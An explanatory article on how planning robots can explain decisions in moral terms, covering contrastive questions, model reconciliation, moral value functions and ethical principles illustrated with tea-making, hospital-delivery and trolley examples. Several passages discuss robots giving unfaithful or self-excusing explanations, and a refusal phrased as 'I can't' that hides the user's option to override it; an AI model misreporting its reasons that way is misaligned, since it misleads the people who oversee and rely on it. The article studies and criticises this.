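# How robots can explain their decisions on moral grounds

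## Plans, explanations and justifications

Moral explanation in robotics is the study of how a robot can explain its decisions by referring to relevant values and norms (rules of conduct such as "do not leave the shop with unpaid goods"), as well as to its goals and costs. It draws on automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program works out a sequence of actions before a machine carries them out, and on machine ethics, which tries to build moral considerations into software. It also draws on psychology and philosophy, which have long studied how people explain themselves to one another. Robots with planners already tidy rooms and inspect underwater equipment. Once such robots share homes, shops and pavements with people, those people ask why the robots acted as they did, and some of their questions are moral.

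### Planning models and plans

A planner works from a planning model, which formally describes the starting state, the goal, and the available actions with their conditions and effects. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, write the model as a tuple, Π = ⟨V, A, s₀, s⋆⟩. V is a finite set of true-or-false variables. A is the set of actions, each a pair ⟨pre, eff⟩, where pre lists the facts that must hold before the robot can take the action and eff lists the facts that the action brings about. The starting state s₀ gives a value to every variable, while the goal s⋆ gives values only to those that matter for success.

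Suppose a household robot has to make tea with milk. It has no milk, but a flatmate keeps a carton in the fridge. The variables haveMilk, flatmateHasMilk, delivered and teaMade are enough to describe the situation. At the start only flatmateHasMilk is true, and the goal is teaMade. The robot has four actions.

| Action | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Take the flatmate's milk | flatmateHasMilk | haveMilk; not flatmateHasMilk |
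| Order milk | none | delivered |
| Bring in the delivery | delivered | haveMilk |
| Make tea | haveMilk | teaMade |

Taking the flatmate's milk and then making tea is a plan. Taking the milk makes haveMilk true, which satisfies the condition for making tea, and the final state contains teaMade. Making tea straight away is not a plan, because that condition is not met in the starting state. Ordering milk, bringing it in and making tea is also a plan, but it is one action longer. A planner that minimises the number of actions therefore returns the plan that takes the flatmate's milk.

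The goal fixes teaMade and leaves the other three variables free, so a final state in which the flatmate has lost her milk counts as a success as much as one in which she still has it. Krarup and colleagues take another example from the film *Robot & Frank*. Frank, a retired jewel thief, discovers that his care robot does not distinguish legal acts from criminal ones, and has it help him plan a heist to impress a woman, Jennifer. The heist reaches the goal. It is also permissible under Frank's own principle, which is that the plan with the best result should be chosen. Under other principles it is impermissible, and the tuple does not specify which principle should apply.

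### Three questions to put to a robot

A person watching the tea robot might ask what it is doing, why it chose this plan, or why the plan was morally acceptable. The robot is taking milk from the fridge and making tea. It chose this plan because the plan takes two actions and any other takes at least three. This fully explains the planner's choice, but it does not tell the flatmate whether the robot was entitled to her milk. Printing every state the planner examined would not tell her either, because the planner never evaluated whether the robot may take other people's things.

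*Explaining in Time* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2021) describes a similar incident on a real street in Pittsburgh, where a delivery robot trapped a student in a wheelchair by standing on the kerb cut that the student needed. Its designers had programmed it to wait there until the light let it cross. "I am waiting for the light" would have been a correct answer to the second question, but a poor one to give the student. The paper also describes the reverse case, in which a robot low on power stays put because a child is blocking its charging station. Unless the robot mentions the child, an onlooker sees only that it has failed to recharge.

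Arnold and colleagues sort the demands on a robot a little differently, into causal (how it came to act on its decision), purposive (which goal or task the action served) and norm-related (which social constraints the system recognises). The first two both fall under "why this plan?", but separating them is useful because a moral assessment often depends on what caused the action. A robot that drops a cup because its gripper failed has done something different from one that drops it because it mistakenly believed a user told it to, and an observer cannot tell the two apart by looking at the broken cup.

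In the dilemma experiments that Malle and Scheutz review in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, most participants readily passed moral judgment on a robot's decision, although about 30% rejected the idea of an artificial moral agent.

### Justification and moral competence

An explanation is an account of why the robot acted as it did. A justification is an explanation that names the norms or values the action upheld. For example, "It took fewer steps" explains the tea robot's choice but does not justify it.

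The best-known version of this distinction in robotics comes from the computer scientist Pat Langley, whose *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency* (2019) defines three abilities. A system has explainable agency if it can give the reasons for its activities on request, as when a self-driving car reports that it chose a route because it had few traffic lights and was still reasonably short. It has normative agency if it follows its society's norms as far as possible, including laws and informal customs such as not cutting in front of another vehicle. It has justified agency if it follows those norms and also explains its activities in terms of them.

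His main example is a driver who takes a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital. The driver speeds, runs red lights and briefly drives along the pavement, while taking care not to hit anyone. Asked about it later, he answers that his friend's life was in danger and that saving it mattered more than traffic law and politeness. This is a norm conflict, a situation in which no available plan satisfies every norm. Nearly all of the driver's answer concerns which norms took priority over others, rather than his own aims, so a listener who disagrees with that ranking knows where to object.

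Langley's definition of justified agency requires the agent to follow society's norms, so it leaves no obvious place for a robot that broke a norm without good reason and admits it. Such a robot explains its action in moral terms but cannot justify it. A useful system must also be able to make such admissions, because a machine that can only defend its conduct gives listeners no way to discover that it acted badly.

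Langley also hypothesizes that any system with explainable and normative agency will have justified agency too, without further machinery. He stresses that this does not follow from the definitions and needs experiments. His intuition is that norms are a kind of goal, so whatever lets an agent report on its goals will let it report on its norms. The hypothesis could fail if norms need richer explanations than goals do. He proposes testing it by building the two abilities separately, merging them and seeing whether they produce acceptable moral explanations, but he reports no results. *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to early evidence. It adopts Langley's definition and, in line with his intuition, expresses a shopping robot's task and its rule against stealing in one formal language. The robot can then answer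 questions about both. But one simulated shop with two items for sale is weak evidence, and the team still had to write separate procedures for comparing courses of action and for translating logic into English.

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026), a paper on when machines should refuse orders, defines justification more strictly than Langley does. It requires a justification to show both why the machine made its decision and why another decision would not have been possible. The hospital driver would not meet this standard, because he could have driven slowly. The paper also classifies grounds for refusal by whether the user may override them. A user can override a refusal made because the act is unethical, antisocial or illegal, but not one made on grounds of feasibility. A robot that says "I can't" when it means "I shouldn't" therefore hides from the user the option to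 override it. Arnold and colleagues are wary of the word "justification" itself. They want robots to cite norms, but mainly to describe accurately why an action occurred, and they fear that talk of justification encourages designers to have a machine excuse itself.

Citing norms is one part of a larger ability. Malle and Scheutz (2014), in *Moral Competence in Social Robots*, divide human moral competence into four components and propose each as a target for robots:

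- a system of norms, with the language and concepts needed to communicate about them
- moral cognition and affect, which cover judging and reacting to conduct
- moral decision making and action
- moral communication

Moral communication includes objecting to what others do and accounting for one's own violations by justifying them, apologising or promising to do better. A robot could choose well without being able to explain its choice, or choose badly despite having a good stock of moral phrases.

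A robot can misrepresent its own ethics by accident. Williams, Jackson and Lockshin (2018), in *A Bayesian Analysis of Moral Norm Malleability during Clarification Dialogues*, point out that many language systems ask for clarification as soon as they detect an ambiguity, before any ethical check has an action to examine. If a user tells such a robot to run over Tina, it may ask which Tina the user means. In the study, 47 American participants imagined a robot with some ethical training standing before two important laboratory computers. They answered questions on seven-point scales, read that a user told the robot to destroy "the computer" and that the robot asked whether the user meant the left one or the right one, and then answered again. Average ratings rose from 4.1 to 5.2 for how likely the robot was to comply, from 3.1 to 4.6 for whether the robot considered the destruction permissible,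 and from 2.4 to 3.8 for whether the participants themselves considered it permissible.

These are large shifts for one short question. But there was no comparison group, and the second reading introduced a human order along with the robot's reply. Some participants may have inferred that a person who orders the destruction of a computer has the right to do so. The study provides good evidence that wording can mislead people about a robot's ethics, but weaker evidence that the clarification request alone caused the shifts.

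### Contrastive questions

When people ask why something happened, they rarely want its whole causal history. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveyed over 250 social science publications on explanation, and the first of its main findings is that explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened instead of another that they had in mind, even when they leave the alternative unspoken. A contrastive question states both, as in "why A rather than B?", where B is called the foil.

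The right answer to a why-question depends on its foil, the alternative the questioner has in mind. When the flatmate asks "why did you take my milk?", she may mean "rather than order some", and the answer is that ordering takes an extra action. If she means "rather than make tea without milk", the answer is that the robot could not, because its only tea-making action requires milk. If she means "rather than ask me first", the only honest answer is that asking was never among the planner's options, because the planning model contains no such action. This last foil turns a question about efficiency into a moral complaint. All three answers are true, but a robot that guesses the wrong foil will answer a question she did not ask.

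*Explainable AI* (2017) cites the philosopher Peter Lipton's argument that a contrastive question ("why A rather than B?") is often easier to answer than a plain one ("why A?"), because the explainer needs to know only the difference between the two cases, not the causes they share. The usual method for a robot is to compute a hypothetical plan that does B and compare it with the original. Krarup and colleagues add that Frank can learn the robot's intent by asking "why are we performing a heist?", and can explore the moral implications of other plans by adding "rather than buying Jennifer flowers?"

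Kasenberg and colleagues give an example of a conversation that moves from one kind of answer to the other. Their shopping robot can afford either a pair of glasses or a watch, and its user wants both. The robot says that it bought the glasses and left. When the user asks why it did not leave with everything, it says that it could have, but only by breaking more important rules. When the user asks how that would have been worse, it says that leaving with glasses it had not paid for is worse than leaving without the watch. The user learns only from this last answer that the robot ranks the rule against stealing above the instruction to bring everything home.

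Miller's other findings constrain the answer more than the question. People select one or two causes from many, find causes more satisfying than probabilities, and fit an explanation to what they think the listener believes. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) applies much of this to planning, and treats an unstated foil as any plan the listener thought the robot might follow. Moral explanation is most vulnerable when causes are selected, because a robot that broke one norm to uphold another could leave out the norm it broke and still say only true things.

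These findings describe how people explain things to other people, so it is less certain that they apply to machines than their frequent citation suggests. Miller offers them as a starting point for artificial intelligence, relying on an argument by Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle that people attribute human traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect the same kinds of explanation from them.

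### Transparency and faithful explanation

Transparency is access to how a system decides, and it overlaps with explanation. *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution* (2025) distinguishes the two by the questions they address. Explainability covers the why, the what and the how of a robot's behaviour, while transparency mostly covers the what and the how and leaves the observer to infer the why. If the tea robot let the flatmate read its planning model and search record, it would be fully transparent, but she would have to find the fact that decided the matter herself, whereas an explanation would pick it out for her.

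But the robot may cite the wrong fact. An explanation is faithful if its stated reasons are the ones that produced the decision. Suppose the robot tells the flatmate that it took her milk because she had once offered to share, and she really had. Her offer would be a decent justification, but the explanation is unfaithful because the robot's model has no variable for permission. The robot would have taken the milk even if she had forbidden it. The practical harm is that she would now predict its behaviour wrongly. She could catch the error if she had access to the model, and transparency helps explanation mainly by making such checks possible.

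Langley considers whether plausible rationalisations after the fact should count as explanations when a system's workings are too opaque to report, and he rejects them. He accepts that opaque policies learned from large bodies of training data therefore do not qualify. Arnold and colleagues, who note that roboticists increasingly use such methods, agree with him and are harsher about moral explanations. They argue that if norms do not guide a system's choices, it is crass and manipulative for the system to use a phrase like "I'm just trying to help".

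The risk grows because people readily ascribe thoughts and intentions to robots and can overestimate them as a result, according to *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025). The paper aims for "justified trust", which it defines as confidence in machines whose real capabilities meet people's expectations and which communicate enough for people to understand their behaviour. A fluent moral excuse can make people confident in a robot without helping them understand what it did. Even a faithful explanation may not justify the action. If the robot says "I took your milk because it saved a step", it gives its real reason, but the flatmate can still rightly be annoyed.

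To build a robot that can answer the third question, a designer first needs a planner that can explain an ordinary plan. The designer must then add a moral principle or a set of norms that affects which plan the robot chooses, and a method for extracting the facts that determined the verdict, including a verdict against the robot. The robot must also compare its plan with the alternative the listener has in mind and explain the difference in words this listener can use. Finally, the designer must test with people whether they now understand the decision or only feel better about it.

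## Explaining an ordinary plan

Robots that plan can already answer many ordinary why-questions. Researchers have developed four main methods: tracing what each action makes possible, computing the plan the listener had in mind, working out what every such plan would have in common, and correcting a listener's mistaken belief. Any moral explanation built on these methods has the same limits.

An invented example shows how they differ. A hospital robot has to take medicine from the pharmacy to a nurses' station at night. It can go through a ward where patients are asleep, which takes three minutes, or along the outer corridor, which takes five. The planning model contains the robot's location, whether it has the medicine, and the duration of each action, but nothing about patients. The planner minimises time, so it chooses the route through the ward. The robot wakes several patients, and the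 night nurse asks why it came that way.

### Causal links

Two actions in a plan have a causal link if the earlier one brings about a fact that the later one needs and no action in between undoes that fact. For example, a robot delivering medicine has to be in the ward before it can cross it, and entering the ward puts it there. Crossing the ward then puts the robot at the station, where it has to be to hand over the medicine. To answer "why did you enter the ward?", a program looks up the effects of entering, finds the later action that depends on one of them, and repeats this until it reaches the goal. The program needs only the plan and the conditions and effects of the actions, and it doesn't have to plan again.

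Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, expect such answers to help most in long plans, where the two linked actions can be far apart. In their example, a planner for an electricity network reverses the current through a transformer early in the afternoon, when there is no obvious need to. The reversal lets the network meet peak demand in the evening without exceeding its thermal limits. The planner can't wait until evening because the load would then be too heavy for it to reconfigure anything.

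Causal links can also explain actions that look like faults. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) gives a warehouse example in which the robot Tom prepares shelf 1 and then drives to shelf 2, where it has nothing to do. Only one robot fits at a shelf, so Tom has to leave shelf 1 before a second robot, Jerry, can deliver a pallet there.

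The method's weakness is that every useful action in every valid plan has a chain of links to the goal. Driving to the corridor would also have let the hospital robot reach the station. The nurse therefore learns what crossing the ward was for, which she probably knew, but not why the robot chose the ward over the corridor. The two minutes saved would appear in a causal link only if a later action depended on them. For example, if the colleague who signs for the medicine left the station after four minutes, only the ward route would make the handover possible. Otherwise the robot has to look up the plan's total duration and add it to the answer.

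When a plan is short, Fox and colleagues suspect, "why did you do that?" usually has an unstated foil, which causal links cannot address.

### Model restriction

Fox and colleagues propose running the plan up to the point where the person disagrees, inserting the person's action, and planning again from there. They note that the new plan may just undo that action and return to the old plan. If the nurse asks why the robot did not go to the linen room first, for example, the planner may send it there, turn it round and continue as before. Forbidding the planner to return to the same state does not prevent this, because it can rejoin the old plan a few steps later. In that case, they suggest comparing the resources each plan uses.

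Krarup and colleagues instead turn the whole question into a constraint φ on the plan, such as "never enters the ward". Their constraint operator, ×, combines φ with the planning model Π to give a restricted model Π × φ. Any plan for Π × φ must also be a plan for Π and must satisfy φ. The planner solves the restricted model to produce the hypothetical plan. The system then checks this plan against the original model and displays it beside the original plan. If the person has a further question, the system adds another constraint ψ, giving (Π × φ) × ψ.

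Ordinary planners cannot take such constraints as input, so the team writes them into the model. To force an action into the plan, they add a variable that only this action can make true and require it in the goal. To keep an action out of certain periods, they add a variable that starts true and becomes false if the robot performs the action at the wrong time. The goal then requires the variable to stay true. The same method can rule out an action altogether. If it rules out entering the ward, only the corridor route remains, and the robot can tell the nurse that her alternative would have taken five minutes instead of three. She may still prefer the corridor and tell the robot to use it from now on.

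The team chose its constraints by asking 15 people to question plans in three scenarios. The participants asked 168 questions. Of these, 157 began with "why" and 151 fitted one of seven contrastive forms.

| Form of the question | Times asked | Example for the hospital robot |
|---|---|---|
| Why is action A in the plan, rather than left out? | 75 | Why do you enter the ward at all? |
| Why A at this point, rather than B? | 35 | Why do you enter the ward instead of taking the corridor? |
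| Why is A missing from the plan? | 17 | Why do you never use the corridor? |
| Why not A before (or after) B? | 10 | Why not deliver the linen before you cross the ward? |
| Why A outside a certain period, rather than only within it? | 6 | Why do you cross the ward at night, rather than only by day? |
| Why A at this time, rather than some time earlier or later? | 6 | Why do you set off now, rather than at least an hour later? |
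| Why not A within a certain period? | 2 | Why do you not deliver between seven and eight? |

These people probably asked so few questions about what the system was doing because they knew the planning model well. Krarup and colleagues cite a study of people assessing an agent in the strategy game StarCraft, in which over 70% of the questions began with "what". A patient woken by a robot is more like the people in the StarCraft study.

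The method also requires the person and the planner to share a vocabulary. The nurse cannot ask "why this route, rather than one that wakes nobody?", because the model has no variable for waking anybody. She has to ask something like "why this route, rather than one that avoids the ward?" instead. This works because she knows where the patients are sleeping, but the robot does not learn why she objects.

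The planner can also satisfy a constraint in a pointless way. When the team asked why Tom does not prepare shelf 4, the planner returned a plan in which Tom prepares shelf 4, never uses it and carries on as before, taking about 23 minutes instead of 20. The team then required the suggested action to contribute to the goal through a chain of causal links. In the new plan, which takes 29 minutes, Tom puts a pallet down on shelf 4, picks it straight up again and takes it to its proper destination. This meets the stricter constraint, but nobody who suggested preparing shelf 4 would have had it in mind. Such a weak alternative makes the robot's own choice look better than it was, which is a more serious problem when the robot is defending its conduct than when it is explaining how it moves pallets.

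In tests on 840 restricted problems, the planner failed to find an alternative plan for 86 within the time limit, which was three minutes for all but one of the underlying problems. When this happens, the robot cannot tell the nurse whether her alternative is impossible or only hard to find. On some of the harder problems, the restricted model led to a better plan than the original model did, because the planner had not found the best plan the first time. In those cases, the truthful answer to "why not B?" is that B would have been better.

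In a second study, 20 volunteers questioned the warehouse plan in two groups of ten. Everyone saw the hypothetical plans beside the original, but only one group also saw the differences and costs highlighted. That group's median satisfaction rating was 4 out of 5, compared with 3 in the other group. The result supports highlighting, but it does not show that hypothetical plans help, because both groups had them. The reported p-value of about one in ten million also overstates the certainty. It is too small for the reported test result with only 20 people, and is consistent with treating each rating as if it came from a different person.

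### Dependencies between plan properties

The robot has shown the nurse a corridor plan that takes five minutes, but she may wonder whether another plan that avoids the ward takes only four. Krarup and colleagues describe a method by Eifler and colleagues (2020) that reports which other properties any plan with the feature a person asks about would have, rather than presenting one such plan.

The underlying relation is a dependency, in which property p entails property q if every plan for Π that satisfies p also satisfies q. In the hospital, p could be "avoids the ward" and q "takes at least five minutes". A program tests the dependency by looking for a counterexample, here a plan that avoids the ward and takes less than five minutes. The model contains only two sensible routes, so there is none. The robot can then say that every route avoiding the ward takes at least five minutes, which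 is a stronger claim than saying that one such route does.

The stronger claim requires a proof about all plans, and such proofs take a lot of computation. Fox and colleagues note that planners are typically not very effective at proving that no plan exists. They add that even when a program has searched every possibility, it is extremely hard to turn that search into a short argument a person can follow. If a planner runs out of time before it finds a plan, that does not prove that no plan exists.

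The method also needs a list of properties to relate to one another. If the designers put "wakes no patient" on the list, and the model records which actions wake patients, the robot can report that any route that wakes no patient takes at least five minutes. The nurse would then know what the robot gave up and what it gained, but not whether there was any good reason to put saving two minutes above the patients' sleep. If the designers leave the property out, as they did in the example, the robot can list every dependency it has found without mentioning the patients.

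### Model reconciliation

So far the nurse has had accurate beliefs about the hospital. Suppose instead that she thinks the second stretch of the corridor takes half a minute, because she does not know that a fire door there opens slowly for the robot. By her estimate, the corridor route takes two and a half minutes and is faster than the ward route. The most useful thing the robot can tell her is that the second stretch takes three minutes, because she can then work out that the ward route is faster.

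Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) built a general method on this idea in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. It starts with the robot's planning model, the listener's version of that model, and a plan that is optimal in the robot's model, meaning that it has the lowest possible cost. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* defines an explanation in this setting as an update to the listener's model that makes the robot's plan optimal there too. An explanation is complete when C(π*, M̂) = C*(M̂), where π* is the robot's plan, M̂ is the listener's updated model, C(π*, M̂) is the cost of the robot's plan in that model, and C*(M̂) is the cost of the best plan in that model. A minimally complete explanation is the smallest update that meets this condition.

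To find it, the program breaks both models into small statements, such as "the second stretch of the corridor takes three minutes". It starts with the listener's model and changes one statement at a time to match the robot's model. After each change, it recomputes the best plan and checks whether the robot's plan is now as good. It tries small sets of changes before large ones. In the hospital example, one change is enough.

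The paper's example is a Fetch, a mobile robot with one arm, that has to carry a block to another place. It must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before moving, or it may topple over. In the robot's model, tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so the plan is to pick up the block, tuck, move and put the block down. The listener does not know that moving requires either precaution, so they see no point in the tuck. The smallest complete explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. It leaves out the torso because the listener can see why the tuck is necessary without knowing about the torso.

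This brevity can cause trouble later. If the listener learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, but still does not know that tucking the arm lowers it, the robot's plan will look impossible, and a true fact will have undone the explanation. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further correction can undo it. To make its explanation monotonic, the robot could add that tucking the arm also lowers the torso. It could also list every difference between the two models, which is safe but could take a very long time.

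The method needs much more information than model restriction does. The program must have the listener's model in the same formal language as the robot's, and it assumes that the listener can find an optimal plan as well as the planner can. The 2017 paper acknowledges that a real robot would have to learn the listener's model. Krarup and colleagues avoid both assumptions by letting people ask their own questions, but people then have to discover their own mistakes.

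*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey of the field, gives a standard that fits both approaches: an explanation should let the listener verify that the robot's plan follows from the problem, and that the alternative either does not follow or is no better.

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people explain plans in this way themselves. Participants played a search-and-rescue robot and explained 12 routes to a teammate with an outdated map by marking corrections on it. The 12 participants not told to be brief mostly marked every difference. The 10 told to use as little information as possible mostly gave minimally complete explanations, which contain only the smallest sufficient correction. This shows that people can find such explanations, but not that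 they would choose to explain by correcting a map, since the experimenters had told them to. In both groups, people were more confident that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added explanations in their own words.

Moral disagreement causes a deeper problem for model reconciliation. Suppose the nurse knows how long each route takes but considers waking a ward as bad as a ten-minute delay. Her model then rates the ward route at 13 minutes and the corridor at 5, while the robot's model rates the ward route at 3. The smallest correction that makes the robot's plan optimal is to remove the ten-minute penalty from her model. By the formal definition this is a complete explanation, and it has the same form as the correction about the fire door. But the nurse had made no mistake. She cared about waking the ward, which the robot's model left out, and the correction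 removes that concern from her model too.

She would at least learn from the correction that the robot gives no weight to the patients' sleep. Chakraborti and colleagues also allow that a listener might respond by negotiating a change to the robot's model, but their algorithms change only the listener's model. The algorithms cannot distinguish a false belief from a different value, because a planning model can represent both as a cost.

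### Turning comparisons into sentences

A nurse on a night shift will not want to compare two plans. One of the volunteers who questioned the warehouse plan asked for explanations as sentences, and another wanted "an argument for the usage of one thing over anything else". In an earlier experiment, described in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020) generated short, spoken-style reasons for a robot's route across a grid and showed them to 100 people recruited online.

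Their planner allows for actions that fail. In the paper's example, the robot moves as intended with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays where it is. The program first finds the critical positions, where the best and worst available moves differ by more than a set amount. At one such position, moving east leaves the robot an expected 5.7 squares from its destination, compared with 9.7 for moving south. The program then explains the move east by citing the shorter route, the number of choices the robot will still have later, or both.

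Each participant saw seven types of explanation for each of three maps, and rated on a five-point scale how well they understood each explanation and how much they trusted it to be correct. The simplest explanation only described a move, as in "We move east at grid 10." Adding that the move led to the shortest route raised both ratings. Adding instead that it left the most flexible route raised understanding but hardly affected trust. Describing only the critical moves saved people time but lowered their understanding compared with describing the whole route. When they had to choose, 57.7% preferred the whole route and 26.3% the shorter version.

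The most elaborate explanation combined the critical moves with both kinds of reason. According to the abstract, the contrastive explanations increased understanding, but according to the results section, this combined version did not increase it as Chen and colleagues had predicted. The main finding is therefore that a short reason helps understanding and leaving out steps harms it. Even this rests on people's ratings of their own understanding, since nobody tested whether they could predict what the robot would do on a new map. The analysis also treated 2,100 ratings from 100 people as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

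The sentences are contrastive only in how the program computes them, because none names the move the robot rejected. They also leave out the consideration with the most moral weight, the risk of hitting pedestrians or cyclists. The paper's introduction mentions this risk as something a route planner might minimise, but the reasons participants read concern only distance and flexibility.

*Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans* (Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues, 2025) goes further towards a full verbal comparison. It considers a robot that has two complete plans, perhaps because someone said "bring me a drink" without saying which, and has to choose one and explain its choice. The system records each plan's cost, expected duration and number of tasks in an ontology, a formal vocabulary of categories and relations. The system then uses logical rules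 to infer which plan is better in each respect, and turns the differences into text at a chosen level of detail. For the hospital robot, the text would say that the ward plan is faster and that both plans have the same number of tasks.

In tests on several planning problems, the program used less information than an older one and produced shorter texts, mainly because it skipped what the two plans had in common. The tests did not measure whether readers understood the texts. The ontology is easy to extend, and the paper names the expected risk of human injury as a quality that designers could add. They could add the number of patients woken in the same way, but someone would have to estimate that number for each plan and decide how to choose between a faster plan and one that wakes fewer people. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues leave such criteria to the people who use the ontology.

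Many robots don't compute a new plan for each task but follow a behaviour tree, a branching set of conditions and actions. The robot checks the branches in a fixed order and carries out the first one that applies. In *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026) rank explanation methods on a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its three rungs are seeing regularities, acting on the world, and imagining what would have happened otherwise. They put one behaviour-tree method and one causal-link method on the middle rung because these explain what the robot is doing and why. They put the work of Krarup and colleagues on the top rung.

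A program can also get top-rung answers from a behaviour tree by changing one condition and running the tree again. Suppose the hospital robot's tree sends it through the ward whenever the ward door is unlocked. Rerunning the tree with the door locked would send the robot to the corridor, so it could truthfully say "I would have gone round if the door had been locked." Rerunning it with every patient awake, or every patient asleep, would change nothing, because no branch of the tree depends on the patients. An engineer who thinks to run that test would learn something from it, but a program that varies only the conditions in the tree will never run it.

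### Putting the patients into the model

The designers could repair the omission by adding a time penalty for each patient the robot wakes. Suppose that the ward route wakes four patients and the penalty is a quarter of a minute each. The ward route's total is now 4 minutes and the corridor's is still 5, so the robot takes the same route as before, but it can give the nurse a different explanation. It can tell her that the corridor would have let four patients sleep but takes two minutes longer, and that it counts waking four people as a one-minute delay. If the penalty were a whole minute per patient, the ward route's total would be 7. The robot would then take the corridor, and could explain to a doctor waiting for the medicine that it took two minutes longer to avoid waking four patients.

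Both explanations name a value as well as a duration, and the nurse can now object to a specific number. The robot cannot defend that number because the planning model contains the cost but no reason for it. The nurse may also object to using any number, if she thinks a robot should never wake patients just to save time. A cost can only approximate that view, by being too large for any time saved to outweigh. To represent it properly, the designers need a rule about which plans are permissible. Krarup and colleagues later used the constraint operator to impose such rules.

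## Giving the planner an ethical principle

An ethical principle is a general test of whether a plan is permissible. A planner can apply this test only if its model records which actions and facts are morally good or bad. Grandi (2022) divides the work of adding ethics to a planner into three steps: finding the situations that raise a moral question, designing a language for values that may conflict with one another or with the goal, and writing algorithms that compare plans by those values. The simplest language for values is a list of numbers.

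### The moral value function

A moral value function, u: A ∪ F → ℝ, assigns a number to every action in the set A and every fact in the set F, where a fact is a variable or its negation. An action or fact is morally bad if its number is below zero, neutral if it is zero and good if it is above zero. The value of a state is the sum of the values of the facts true in it. Krarup and colleagues use this function to explain plans. Their logical definition of "bad" reverses the inequality, which would make saving a life bad, but they treat negative values as bad in their prose and verdicts.

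These numbers are separate from the costs the planner minimises. If the hospital robot's designers gave −1 to each patient being awake, the two minutes the robot saves by crossing the ward would not offset it. Time would have moral weight only if the model also included a fact such as "the medicine is late".

An action's value need not match the value of its effects. Crossing the ward can be neutral even though waking patients is bad. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) deliberately allows this because, on some moral views, an action is good or bad whatever it brings about. The sum covers only the final state, so if the patients wake and fall asleep again before the robot reaches the station, the disturbance isn't counted. A designer who wants to count it has to add a fact such as "the robot has woken this patient", which stays true once it becomes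 true.

### Deontology, utilitarianism and do-no-harm

Krarup and colleagues define three principles for a plan with actions a₀ to aₙ₋₁ and final state sₙ:

- **Deontology:** the plan is permissible if u(aᵢ) ≥ 0 for every action aᵢ. No action in the plan is bad in itself.
- **Utilitarianism:** the plan is permissible if u(sₙ) ≥ u(s) for every state s that the robot could reach. No better final state is available.
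- **Do-no-harm:** the plan is permissible if, for every fact p in sₙ with u(p) < 0, the plan did not cause p. A plan causes p, on their definition, if p holds at the end and some action in the plan has p as an effect.

The do-no-harm principle comes close to the nurse's view that a robot should never wake patients just to save time. If it is bad for patients to be awake and crossing the ward wakes them, the principle forbids the ward route however many minutes it saves. But it would also forbid that route if the corridor were blocked and someone at the other end needed the medicine urgently.

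Utilitarianism can give strange results because it compares the plan with every reachable state, including states in which the robot never completes its task. Suppose even the corridor route wakes one patient. If the designers gave no moral value to delivering the medicine, staying in the pharmacy would lead to a better state, and no plan that delivers the medicine would be permissible.

The constraint operator turns each principle into a restriction on the planning model, so the planner produces only permissible plans. For deontology, the program deletes every bad action. For do-no-harm, it adds a variable for each bad fact to record whether an action produced it, and requires that at the end either the fact is false or no action produced it. An action that undoes the harm also resets the record, so the robot may do harm as long as it repairs the damage. For utilitarianism, the program lists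 every combination of facts and tries them from best to worst until the planner can reach one. With 20 variables there are more than a million combinations. If the best reachable state does not contain the goal, the program reports that no permissible plan exists.

### Five people against one

Krarup and colleagues illustrate the principles with the trolley problem, a standard thought experiment in moral philosophy. A runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot get off the track. Someone can pull a lever to divert it to another track, where it will kill one person. The model has three variables: 5willdie, 1willdie and done. Only 5willdie is true at the start, and the goal is to make done true.

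| Action | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | none | done |
| Pull | none | not 5willdie; 1willdie; done |

The deaths of the five have a value of −5 and their survival +5. The death of the one has a value of −1 and that person's survival +1. Everything else, including both actions, has a value of 0. Refraining therefore leads to a state worth −5 + 1 = −4, and pulling leads to one worth 5 − 1 = 4.

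| Principle | Refraining | Pulling | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | permissible | permissible | Both actions have a value of 0. |
| Utilitarianism | impermissible | permissible | 4 is the best value that any sequence of actions can reach. |
| Do-no-harm | permissible | impermissible | Pulling has 1willdie as an effect. Refraining does not have 5willdie as an effect. |

A state where everyone survives would be worth 6, but no available action leads to it, so it does not count against pulling the lever. The number of victims affects only the utilitarian verdict. Do-no-harm would still forbid pulling the lever if five hundred people were on the main track.

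### What the modeller decides

Deontology permits pulling the lever, which may surprise readers who know the trolley problem from philosophy. Lindner and Möllney, in *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, reach the same verdict in a similar model and acknowledge that many textbooks give the opposite one. A modeller can get the textbook verdict by giving pulling the lever a negative value. Lindner and Möllney consider this justified if the modeller believes that pulling the lever and causing the death are the same act. The negative value would not change the verdicts of utilitarianism and do-no-harm, because they use only the values of facts.

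The same applies to the footbridge case, a well-known variant in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a big man off a bridge into its path. Many people who would pull the lever would not push the man. Lindner and colleagues give pushing a value of −1 and pulling a value of 0, so their deontological principle likewise permits pulling and forbids pushing. The difference between the two acts comes from the values the modellers entered, not from the principle.

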